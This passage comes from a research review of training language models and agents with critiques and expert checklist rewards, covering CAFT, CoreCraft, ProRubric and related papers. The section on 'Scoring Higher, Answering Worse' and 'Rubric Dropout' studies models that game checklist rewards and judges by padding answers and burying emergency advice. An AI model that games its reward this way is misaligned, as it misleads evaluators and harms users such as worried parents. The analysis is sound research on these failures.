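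The gains were smaller when the test problems came from a different source. When the training and test problems came from different maths datasets, feedback modelling added 4 to 6 points. On WritingBench, which has a wider set of writing tasks, it added only 0.1, while self-distillation added 0.42.

The content of the critiques mattered too, since self-distillation did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. They didn't report this test for feedback modelling. A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise and revise its own answers during use, and doing so improved results further for a few rounds. None of the tasks involved tools, so the evidence that such training helps agents comes from CAFT.

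### What would change with human critics

If people wrote the critiques, the most obvious change would be the time required. CAFT used the equivalent of 1,664 trajectories for each agent on the service tasks. Annotators for the Counsel dataset needed about 20 minutes to check one retail trajectory. At that rate, one person would need about 555 hours to review them all for a single agent. As with ILF, each new agent and each further round would need new critiques. A project using human critiques would therefore have to work with far fewer trajectories.

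Longer tasks are harder still. The failed web searches collected for *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which its researchers considered "prohibitively slow" to read unaided. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested where the errors were, then a person checked each suggestion and wrote the final annotation. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers more than 63,000 steps of coding agents' work, the same model drafted the labels and two people independently reviewed each failed trajectory. Their agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, although both started from the same draft.

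Human critics would need the reference answers as well. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators agreed very well on which step had caused a service agent's failure (a score of 0.91). They had the full task specification, the failure report and three models' suggestions. On longer coding tasks, agreement was 0.67, excluding 24 of the 110 trajectories because no two annotators chose the same step.

A reviewer who knows the answer could also leak it. If the reviewer has the customer's file open and writes "this customer is a silver member", the agent may learn to state membership levels without checking. A safer critique would be "I should have looked up the membership level". Zeng and colleagues asked their critic to write in the first person and to give corrections as exact tool calls. People rarely write like that, so a model would probably have to convert their comments into that form, and each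 conversion could introduce errors.

CAFT trains the agent to repeat the important actions that the critic approves, so it would reinforce any mistakes the critic misses among them. If a hurried reviewer approves the €400 refund, training makes the agent more likely to issue it.

However, people could supply knowledge that the critic lacks. CAFT's gains were smallest when Gemma 4 31B criticised itself, even though it had the reference actions. Those actions cover only what the benchmark scores, while an experienced airline employee might also notice that the agent explained the fee in a way customers tend to misunderstand.

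Zeng and colleagues suggest that CAFT could eventually learn from users' feedback in real use. Users don't see the agent's tool calls or the reference answer, and they may not know the policy, so their critiques would probably resemble those of the uninformed critic. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisy or subjective enough to need filtering first.

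## Expert checklists as rewards for agents, and where the gains carried over

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt an agent makes, and people can't critique nearly that many. Instead, an expert can write 10 to 40 yes-or-no criteria once for each task, and a judge model can score any number of attempts by the share of criteria they meet. This made it possible to train an agent on 16,000 attempts at 1,000 tasks in CoreCraft, a simulated workplace.

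The drawback is that the expert has to decide what matters before seeing the attempt. Suppose the airline agent refunds €300, mentions the deadline, and also promises the customer a free upgrade that the airline doesn't offer. A reviewer would object, but no criterion covers the promise, so the agent gets full marks. The reward also leaves out why or where a criterion failed, whereas even the error labels of 2023 recorded the faulty sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a model can learn to meet more criteria while giving worse answers.

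### Writing criteria that a judge model can apply

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write such checklists and what models learn from them. The researchers all work for Surge AI, which sells human-written training data and training environments and so has a commercial interest in showing that expert criteria work.

Splitting criteria too finely rewards wrong answers, although the usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. Suppose an expert divides "says the refund is €300" into "gives an amount", "gives it in euros" and "gives the right number". An answer of €400 then earns two-thirds of the credit. Surge's experts therefore try to make each criterion the smallest unit that still means something by itself.

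The experts also read several models' answers and restate what the user wants before writing criteria. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Criteria based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Reading the answers also helps the experts anticipate common mistakes, though a model may make new ones as training changes it.

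The expert then tests each criterion with a judge model by grading a reference answer by hand and checking that the judge's verdict matches. If it doesn't, and the wording is ambiguous, the expert rewrites the criterion. Next, the expert edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". Defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonant sounds fixed the problem.

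These checks cover the reference answer and edited versions of it, not the different answers the model will write during training. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5-mini, the judge used in training, agreed with experts on the model's answers. It cites earlier research in which agreement with people was 0.515 for an ordinary judge model and 0.728 for a specially trained one, where 1 is perfect.

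The training set has 1,000 single-message prompts with a median of 19 criteria each. Business writing makes up 39% of the prompts and scheduling 22%, and the rest include sorting data, personal plans and creative writing. A second expert reviewed each prompt and its criteria, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. People wrote the prompts and criteria, a model gave the verdicts, and nobody critiqued or revised the trained model's answers.

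Few answers meet every criterion. If a model meets each of 19 criteria 95% of the time, independently, it meets them all only 38% of the time ($0.95^{19}$). In June 2026, the best of 18 models fully passed 40.4% of the 75 prompts in a separate public benchmark. Rewarding only full success would therefore give many attempts the same score. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them succeed or all fail is

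$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1$ and eight attempts, this is 43%. Scoring each attempt by the share of criteria it meets avoids most of these ties, since an attempt that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15.

### Gains on instruction following

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 900 of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A version of Qwen3 about 60 times larger scored 73.9% without this training. The researchers name no other judge for this test, so GPT-5-mini probably scored it too. The model may therefore have partly learned what this judge accepts.

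The outside tests are stronger evidence because they use other people's criteria and their own grading procedures. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single messages | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier in the conversation | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| AdvancedIF, standing instructions in a system prompt | 22.5 | 34.9 |
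| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |
| MultiChallenge, consistency with its own earlier replies | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| MultiChallenge, using facts from earlier in the conversation | 59.5 | 65.3 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |

AdvancedIF has more than 1,600 prompts, so the overall gain of 8.4 points on it is about five times the standard error from the choice of prompts. That standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The researchers trained only once and advise readers to rely on the rough size of the gains, not the exact figures.

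The single-message part of AdvancedIF is close to the training tasks, since both have expert criteria for complicated requests. The conversations are a new format, and several of the largest gains came in them. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep track of many requirements at once, whether they arrive in one message or over several. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since scores rose by 22.1 points for keeping to earlier instructions and by 5.8 for using earlier facts. MultiChallenge has a fourth category that the paper doesn't list. If the overall score weights the four equally, that category rose by only about 2 points.

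### A simulated workplace for agents

Surge AI's other experiment trained an agent in CoreCraft, a simulation of customer support at an online shop for computer parts. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the simulation in February. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, products, warranties and support tickets. One task asks for every order of a product in November, but the search tool returns at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete.

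Experts wrote the tasks and their criteria, and a judge model checked each attempt's final response. A typical criterion is that the response should say the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. Criteria like this make judging easier, but a judge that reads only the final response could miss that an agent issued the wrong refund if the agent reported issuing the right one.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with about 355 billion parameters, in a single pass through 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each. They then tested it on 150 unseen CoreCraft tasks and four outside benchmarks.

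| Test | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft | Unseen tasks, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Simple | Making one tool call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The 11.4-point CoreCraft gain is reported without an estimate of uncertainty, but on 150 tasks the standard error would be roughly 3 to 5 points. The later paper on ComplexConstraints repeats the results on outside benchmarks but leaves out BFCL Simple, which had the smallest gain.

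Toolathlon is the clearest new-domain test because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. Over three runs of each version of the model, the average score rose from 18.8 ± 2.2 to 25.6 ± 0.6 with training. The researchers call these margins standard deviations, but the trained model's three scores (25.0, 26.9 and 25.0) show that its margin is a standard error. If the other margin is too, the gain is about three standard errors, so luck in individual attempts is unlikely to explain it. The trained agent was also more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It averaged 33.2 steps per task, up from 27.9.

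### Whether the models learned general competence

Mehta and colleagues conclude that training on expert criteria taught "general competencies, not environment-specific heuristics". The Toolathlon result supports part of this, because a model that had learned only CoreCraft's tools and records should not get better at managing servers. The gain is also larger than the 3 to 4 points that Xi and colleagues found outside the training environment, although they used much smaller models and very different tasks.

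But the outside tests cover a narrow range of abilities. All of the small model's tests measure how well it follows instructions, and all of the agent's involve calling tools. The papers report no tests of maths, factual knowledge or other abilities that training might have left unchanged or harmed. The results are more accurately described as improvements in keeping track of requirements and in long tasks with tools than as gains in general competence.

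There is also no evidence that expert criteria caused the transfer. Testing this would require training the same models on the same tasks with a different reward, such as model-written criteria or a single overall score. Surge's researchers did not make this comparison and list it as future work. Reinforcement learning on any varied set of tool-using tasks might have had a similar effect. In ToolRL, an earlier project they cite, rewarding correct tool calls also helped models use unfamiliar tools.

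The CoreCraft paper argues that the gains on Toolathlon were broadest on tasks structured like CoreCraft's, such as those that involve looking up data in several steps. But it lists scores by category only for the trained model, so readers can't see which categories improved. The trained model scored highest on data analysis and finance (37.8%) and on web pages, forms and documents (36.7%), but the untrained model may have done best on those too.

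To support having people write the rubrics, Mehta and colleagues cite RubricBench, which found that judgements based on human-written rubrics were about 27 percentage points more accurate than those based on model-written ones. The difference is large, but it concerns how well rubrics identify good answers, not how well models learn from them. Surge AI has published the 75 benchmark prompts, but its data statement doesn't mention the 1,000 training prompts, which other researchers would need to repeat the experiment.

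### Smaller tests outside the training tasks

Transfer was much weaker in an academic experiment with expert criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 320 single-message prompts from AdvancedIF, which average 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and cost about $12 for the whole run.

The average score on 81 other AdvancedIF prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, or about 0.3 more criteria met per prompt. Even this gain is probably too high, because the researchers tested ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on these same prompts and reported the best. When they generated new answers and used GPT-5.4-mini as judge, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant.

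The outside test was IFEval, which a program scores. Scores rose or stayed the same for eight of its nine types of instruction, and the largest gains were 4.5 points for punctuation and 3.8 for required content. The overall improvement was not significant (p = 0.28). This shows how little can carry over from a small run, but it doesn't contradict the Surge results, because the training set was about a third the size of Surge's and had far fewer criteria per prompt. The criteria that improved most in training concerned style, phrasing and format, while some of those about facts and content remained unmet.

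Other projects also use models to write the criteria. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered without seeing the source passage, and a judge model that could see it scored the answers. After training, the average score on unseen questions from the same collection rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers from the documents.

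The researchers also tested the model on four benchmarks that didn't come from the documents:

| Benchmark | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Main | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA Diamond | The most carefully checked GPQA questions | 24.24% | 32.32% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 84.53% | 85.44% |

The science gains are the largest, as expected after training on scientific questions, but they should be counted as one result because the Diamond questions are a subset of Main. The GSM8K gain is 12 of 1,319 questions and could easily be chance.

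GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model did no better than guessing. Bhattarai and colleagues think that training taught habits such as precise wording and step-by-step justification. Training might also have fixed a simpler problem, such as failing to finish answers in the required format. They didn't test the fine-tuned model on these benchmarks, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on the criteria. They did only one training run and didn't compare the judge's assessments with human ones.

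*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports a smaller gain, on test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. Its researchers trained three models on everyday chatbot conversations with generated criteria, then tested them on 1,000 difficult health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Average scores were about 2 to 3 points higher than the original models'. The source of the criteria may affect what carries over. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on research tasks and found that Gemini's criteria gave the most balanced gains across research tasks and expert reasoning questions, while GPT-5's mainly helped agents cover more of the criteria on research tasks.

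### Expert criteria for search queries

Bansal and colleagues, who work for the investment company Vanguard, studied a smaller change between training and use. Their model, with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria with weights $w_c$: keeping the user's meaning (0.35), including the important names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean, searchable line of text (0.15). A judge model gives each criterion a score $s_c$ of 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is

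$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

The first term is higher when passages containing the answer appear near the top of the search results. The researchers tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for $a$, which sets how much this term counts. A query that scores 1 for names and dates and 2 for everything else gets 0.875 from the expert criteria.

The retrieval term also depends on how many results it considers. The researchers trained some models with the top 3 results and others with the top 10, then tested each model with both cutoffs. The table shows how often the results included the answer. The ranges cover the three values of $a$.

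| Reward | Trained on top 3, tested on top 3 | Trained on top 10, tested on top 3 | Trained on top 10, tested on top 10 | Trained on top 3, tested on top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% | 71.91% | 83.32% | 83.32% |
| Retrieval only | 71.94% | 68.98% | 81.96% | 80.90% |
| Retrieval and expert criteria | 73.62–74.00% | 73.56–73.63% | 83.91–83.94% | 82.86–83.10% |

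With the retrieval reward alone, changing from 10 results to 3 lowered performance by about 3 points and made the model's queries worse than the original questions. The drop was less than half a point with expert criteria. This is probably because a query that returns the answer in eighth place is good enough for a reward based on ten results, but useless to a system that reads three. The expert criteria apply to the query itself, so they don't depend on the number of results.

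The advantage is less clear in the other direction. Every model trained on 3 results and tested on 10 lost about a point, and even those trained with expert criteria did slightly worse than the original questions. Each figure comes from one training run, but the test used about 9,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 3-point loss.

The task also stayed the same. Although the paper is about financial services, all the training and test questions came from Natural Questions, a general collection of Google searches. The judge also used a general-purpose version of the criteria. The experiment shows that expert criteria can still work when the search system changes, but it doesn't test whether they carry over to a specialist subject.

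### Comparing behaviour across environments

Developers would benefit from knowing which new environments a given kind of training will help with. *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the agents' behaviour. It used criteria to describe what agents do, while the reward still came from the environments.

Language models wrote the criteria by naming behaviours in trajectories from a weak agent and a strong one. After merging similar names, the researchers had 82 behaviours, such as "revises plan after failure" and "repeats failed action". A judge model marks which of these appear in a trajectory, whether each is good or bad, and how often it occurs. Adding up the counts over many trajectories gives a profile. The similarity of two profiles $q$ and $v$ is

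$$\mathrm{sim}(q, v) = \frac{\sum_r q_r v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r q_r^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r v_r^2}}$$

where $q_r$ and $v_r$ are the counts of behaviour $r$. Only the mix of behaviours matters, not the total. Suppose agents in a web shop repeat a failed action 30 times and revise their plan 10 times. A household profile with counts of 3 and 1 has a similarity of 1, while one with counts of 1 and 3 has a similarity of $60/100 = 0.6$.

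The researchers trained an agent for 500 steps on WebShop alone. Every 25 steps, they measured its reward in WebShop and three other environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), DBBench (database queries) and AppWorld (everyday apps). They compared each environment's improvement since the first measurement with the similarity between its profile and the WebShop training profile. They then repeated the experiment with an agent trained only on DBBench. The table shows rank correlations for the three environments each agent wasn't trained on, where 1 means greater similarity always went with greater improvement.

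| Measure of similarity | Trained on WebShop | Trained on DBBench |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad behaviours | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Good behaviours only | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| Bad behaviours only | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Behaviours grouped into 11 broad skills | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Parameter changes that each environment's reward favours | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Full profiles tracked improvement better than the more traditional gradient-based measure in the last row. Detail also helped, because grouping behaviours into broad skills made environments look more alike than they were. Two environments can both involve "tool usage" and have little else in common. Including WebShop in the first analysis raised the correlation to 0.81, but the agent had trained on WebShop, so a close match and a large improvement were to be expected there.

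These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The 57 data points in the first column come from one training run, with 19 measurements in each of three environments. Successive measurements of the same agent are not independent, so lasting differences between the three environments could produce much of the correlation. The result for good behaviours alone also changed from clearly negative to clearly positive when the training environment changed.

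The judge also sees each trajectory's reward and follows different instructions for successes and failures. If an agent starts to succeed in both WebShop and ALFWorld, the judge will mark more good behaviours in both, and the profiles may become more alike for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate behaviour from success. When the judge marked the same trajectories again, the correlations changed by at most 0.06, but this shows only that its marks were consistent.

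The researchers also compared similarity and improvement at the same point in training, after running the agent in the new environment, so they did not predict improvement in advance. A developer who has already run the agent there can just look at the reward. A forecast would use profiles from before training to predict in which environments the agent will improve.

The profiles were more directly useful for choosing training data. The full RISED method trains the agent on WebShop, ALFWorld and DBBench together. At each step, the agent attempts 128 tasks, and RISED keeps the 64 whose profiles best represent the batch without repeating one another. It also adds the good behaviours to a self-teacher's prompt and warnings about common bad ones to the agent's next training prompts.

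With RISED, a 3-billion-parameter agent had an average success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary GRPO and 53.0% for the best alternative. For a 4-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 58.5%, 51.6% and 57.9%. RISED led the best alternative by only about a percentage point, and each training step took 63% longer than with ordinary GRPO. The test tasks were new but came from the same three environments as the training tasks, so the results don't show whether choosing data by behaviour helps an agent in an environment it hasn't trained in.

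## When a model meets more criteria and answers worse

Checklist rewards have produced gains on some outside tests, but a checklist includes only what its writer thought of. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, released in September 2026, examines what happens when a model is trained to meet as many criteria as it can. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO and the usual weighted-sum reward. After training, both models met more criteria, but their answers were much less suited to the people asking.

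### Why a sum rewards covering everything

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever, and the checklist has ten equally weighted criteria. One requires the answer to say clearly when to seek emergency care. Each of the other nine requires mentioning something useful, such as fluids, light clothing or how to take a temperature. A short answer that gives the emergency advice and mentions fluids and clothing scores 3/10. A long answer that mentions all nine minor points but omits the emergency advice scores 9/10. If the long answer also describes tropical diseases and recommends a brain scan, it still scores 9/10, because no criterion covers what to leave out.

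Training also favours the criteria that are easiest to learn. If the model gives the right emergency advice half the time, raising this to 60% would take a lot of practice and increase the expected reward by 0.01. Mentioning fluids every time instead of one time in five would take almost no learning and increase it by 0.08.

The researchers found this incentive in a real reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about a point, so the last two changes were no larger than noise. An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one extra checklist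 item and score about 6 points higher.

### The damage on medical questions

Language models wrote the training criteria, which came from a dataset described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The dataset's medical questions average more than 30 criteria each. Another model, Doubao-mini, judged the answers during training, and nobody wrote critiques or revisions.

The researchers tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 general criteria, also written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the decision right for the user. One of these general criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures.

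Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested the model during training, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

Answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both general criteria that applied. According to one of them, a wordy referral could distract the user from seeking care.

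DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on complex responses. The scores given by other judges also fell, but by very different amounts. Those from GPT-5.6-luna fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while those from Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, fell from 78.0 to 69.8. It is therefore much more certain that scores fell than that they fell by 28 points.

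Judges that compared the two models' answers without seeing the criteria also preferred the untrained model. Leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal in May, in a medical model trained with a more accurate judge. Three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

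The two papers explain the reversal differently. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the checklists, where about 90% of the weight rewarded including something and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores for separate criteria.

### How ProRubric works

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for but groups them so that they have to hold together:

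1. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads a question and its checklist and sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It ends each description with a failure clause, which names something that fails the dimension whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care.
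4. Each dimension receives the total weight of its criteria.
5. During training, the judge gives one verdict per dimension.

The reward is still a weighted sum, with dimensions in place of criteria. A dimension counts only if the answer passes all of it.

In one training example, a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what could be causing it. ProRubric turns 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four dimensions: emergency recognition (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that doesn't recommend urgent evaluation loses all 59 emergency recognition points, a quarter of the reward, no matter how many other emergency criteria it meets.

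Grouping changes which improvements are worth making. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, and let $s$ be the share of the total weight that the criterion's dimension carries. If the criteria are independent, an increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

$$s \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the same dimension. Take 12 equal criteria in three dimensions of four. Under a plain sum, each criterion has a rate of 1/12, or 0.083. Under ProRubric, the rate is 0.243 if the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time, but only 0.009 if it meets each of them 30% of the time. Isolated mentions earn almost nothing, and completing a nearly finished dimension earns a lot.

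### What the grouping recovered

The table shows the smaller model's results under different rewards.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
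| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost and had higher coverage than the weighted sum, but its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers point out that the reward is still a sum across dimensions, so longer answers still tend to earn more reward. The dimensions are also strict. In the car accident example, an answer fails the dimension on tests if it doesn't mention CT scans of both regions, even though the person asked only about causes.

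Length alone doesn't explain the damage, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria didn't help either. Penalizing the model for moving away from its untrained version restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning.

The results support the claim that adding up separate verdicts causes much of the harm, but they give less support to ProRubric's design. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues had already tested a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score. Here that method worked as well as ProRubric, and slightly better at the larger size (47.6 against 45.8). Giving partial credit within dimensions also made almost no difference. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points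 of appropriateness and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's dimensions and judged the results, which might have favoured ProRubric. GPT-5.6-luna also scored ProRubric (20.3) above the weighted sum (14.4), but slightly below the overall score (21.6) and the unrewritten groups (22.4).

The added criterion in the table is that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person. Adding it to the plain sum, with between a sixth and a third of the total weight, recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. The researchers don't count this as part of ProRubric because the criterion is so close to what the test measures. The gain still suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues are partly right, and that gaps in the checklist matter as well as how the scores are combined.

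Strict all-or-nothing rules can also hurt performance. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that gives a criterion no credit when another criterion it depends on fails. With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 with a plain sum and 72.6 when the credit was reduced gradually. Under the gradual method, a criterion keeps 60% of its credit if a strong prerequisite has a 50% chance of being met. However, the paper's medical test was HealthBench coverage, which wouldn't reveal whether answers had become less appropriate.

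### Results on seven benchmarks

The researchers also trained models for writing, dialogue and science. They tested each reinforcement-learning model only in the domain it was trained in, although they call the table below a cross-domain evaluation. The supervised fine-tuning columns show results for a single model trained on all four domains. Its training targets were GPT-5.1 answers, each chosen as the best of six using the checklist.

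| Benchmark | 4B, before | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Fine-tuning | 8B, before | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 64.6 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 53.9 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 27.9 | 35.0 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (dialogue) | 12.9 | 17.3 | 18.6 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 24.8 | 28.6 | 30.6 |
| HealthBench (coverage) | 26.1 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
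| MedQA (medical exams) | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 59.5 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.1 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 42.9 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 31.0 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 51.8 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 49.9 |

With the ordinary weighted sum, scores rose on six of the seven benchmarks for both model sizes. The exception was MedQA, where the smaller model lost 2.6 points and the larger one hardly changed. The largest gains were on WritingBench and ResearchQA, which also use checklists.

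MedQA and GPQA-Diamond have fixed correct answers, so they better test whether the training carried over to a new format. The results are mixed. Scores on GPQA-Diamond rose by 3.6 and 6.9 points, but it has only 198 questions, and the smaller model's three training runs scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4. The subjects weren't new either, because Gunjal and colleagues had chosen the science training questions to match GPQA-Diamond's categories.

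ProRubric had the best average at both sizes but trailed the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which rewards listing everything relevant. It was also behind on GPQA-Diamond at the smaller size, but by less than the variation between runs.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score from 42.9 to 31.0, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. The researchers describe this as a loss outside the model's domain, but its training data included science. Imitating long written answers may have made it worse at multiple-choice questions in particular.

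Yet the same kind of training produced the most appropriate medical answers, scoring 66.3 at the smaller size and 75.6 at the larger, well above the untrained models. The researchers conclude that the checklist data do harm only when they are summed into a reward. But the fine-tuned models also had a different source to learn from, because they imitated answers written by GPT-5.1. Picking the best of six answers also optimizes for the checklist far less strongly than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

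### What a higher checklist score can show

A model can raise its score on its training criteria by giving better answers, by learning what the judge lets pass, or by sacrificing qualities that the checklist leaves out. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Using new questions and a new judge doesn't fully solve this. The coverage test had both, as well as criteria written by physicians instead of models, and scores still improved. It didn't detect the damage because its criteria, like those in training, mostly reward including things. Li and colleagues' main result has the same limitation. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2, but that score measures coverage and doesn't show whether the advice suited the people asking.

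Some research defines success in a way that assumes an answer is better if it meets more criteria. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluate ways of combining criterion scores by checking whether answers that meet more criteria rank higher. By that standard, the long answer about the baby's fever is better because it meets nine criteria and the other answer meets three.

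A stronger judge can catch a model that exploits a weaker judge. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's score on outside medical questions kept rising, while a stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. But both judges applied the same checklists, so neither could penalise a fault that the checklists didn't mention.

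Another approach is to correct scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula that subtracts about 8 points from a HealthBench Hard score for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, which changes how the medical model KMed-31B ranks against GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. This removes the advantage of long answers but doesn't measure whether a short answer contains the right advice.

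Comparisons without criteria can reveal faults that nobody listed, but judges may weigh those faults differently. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers of the model trained with the weighted sum over the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs it decided. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the answers it had preferred for unnecessary or repeated material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It had detected the padding but judged the fuller answers better despite the extra length.

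## When feedback is applied where it does not belong

A model can over-generalise correct feedback. Suppose a user tells an assistant to keep emails to their boss brief. After training on this comment, the assistant writes three short lines to the boss, as it should, but it also writes three short lines to a grieving friend and answers a physics question in one sentence.

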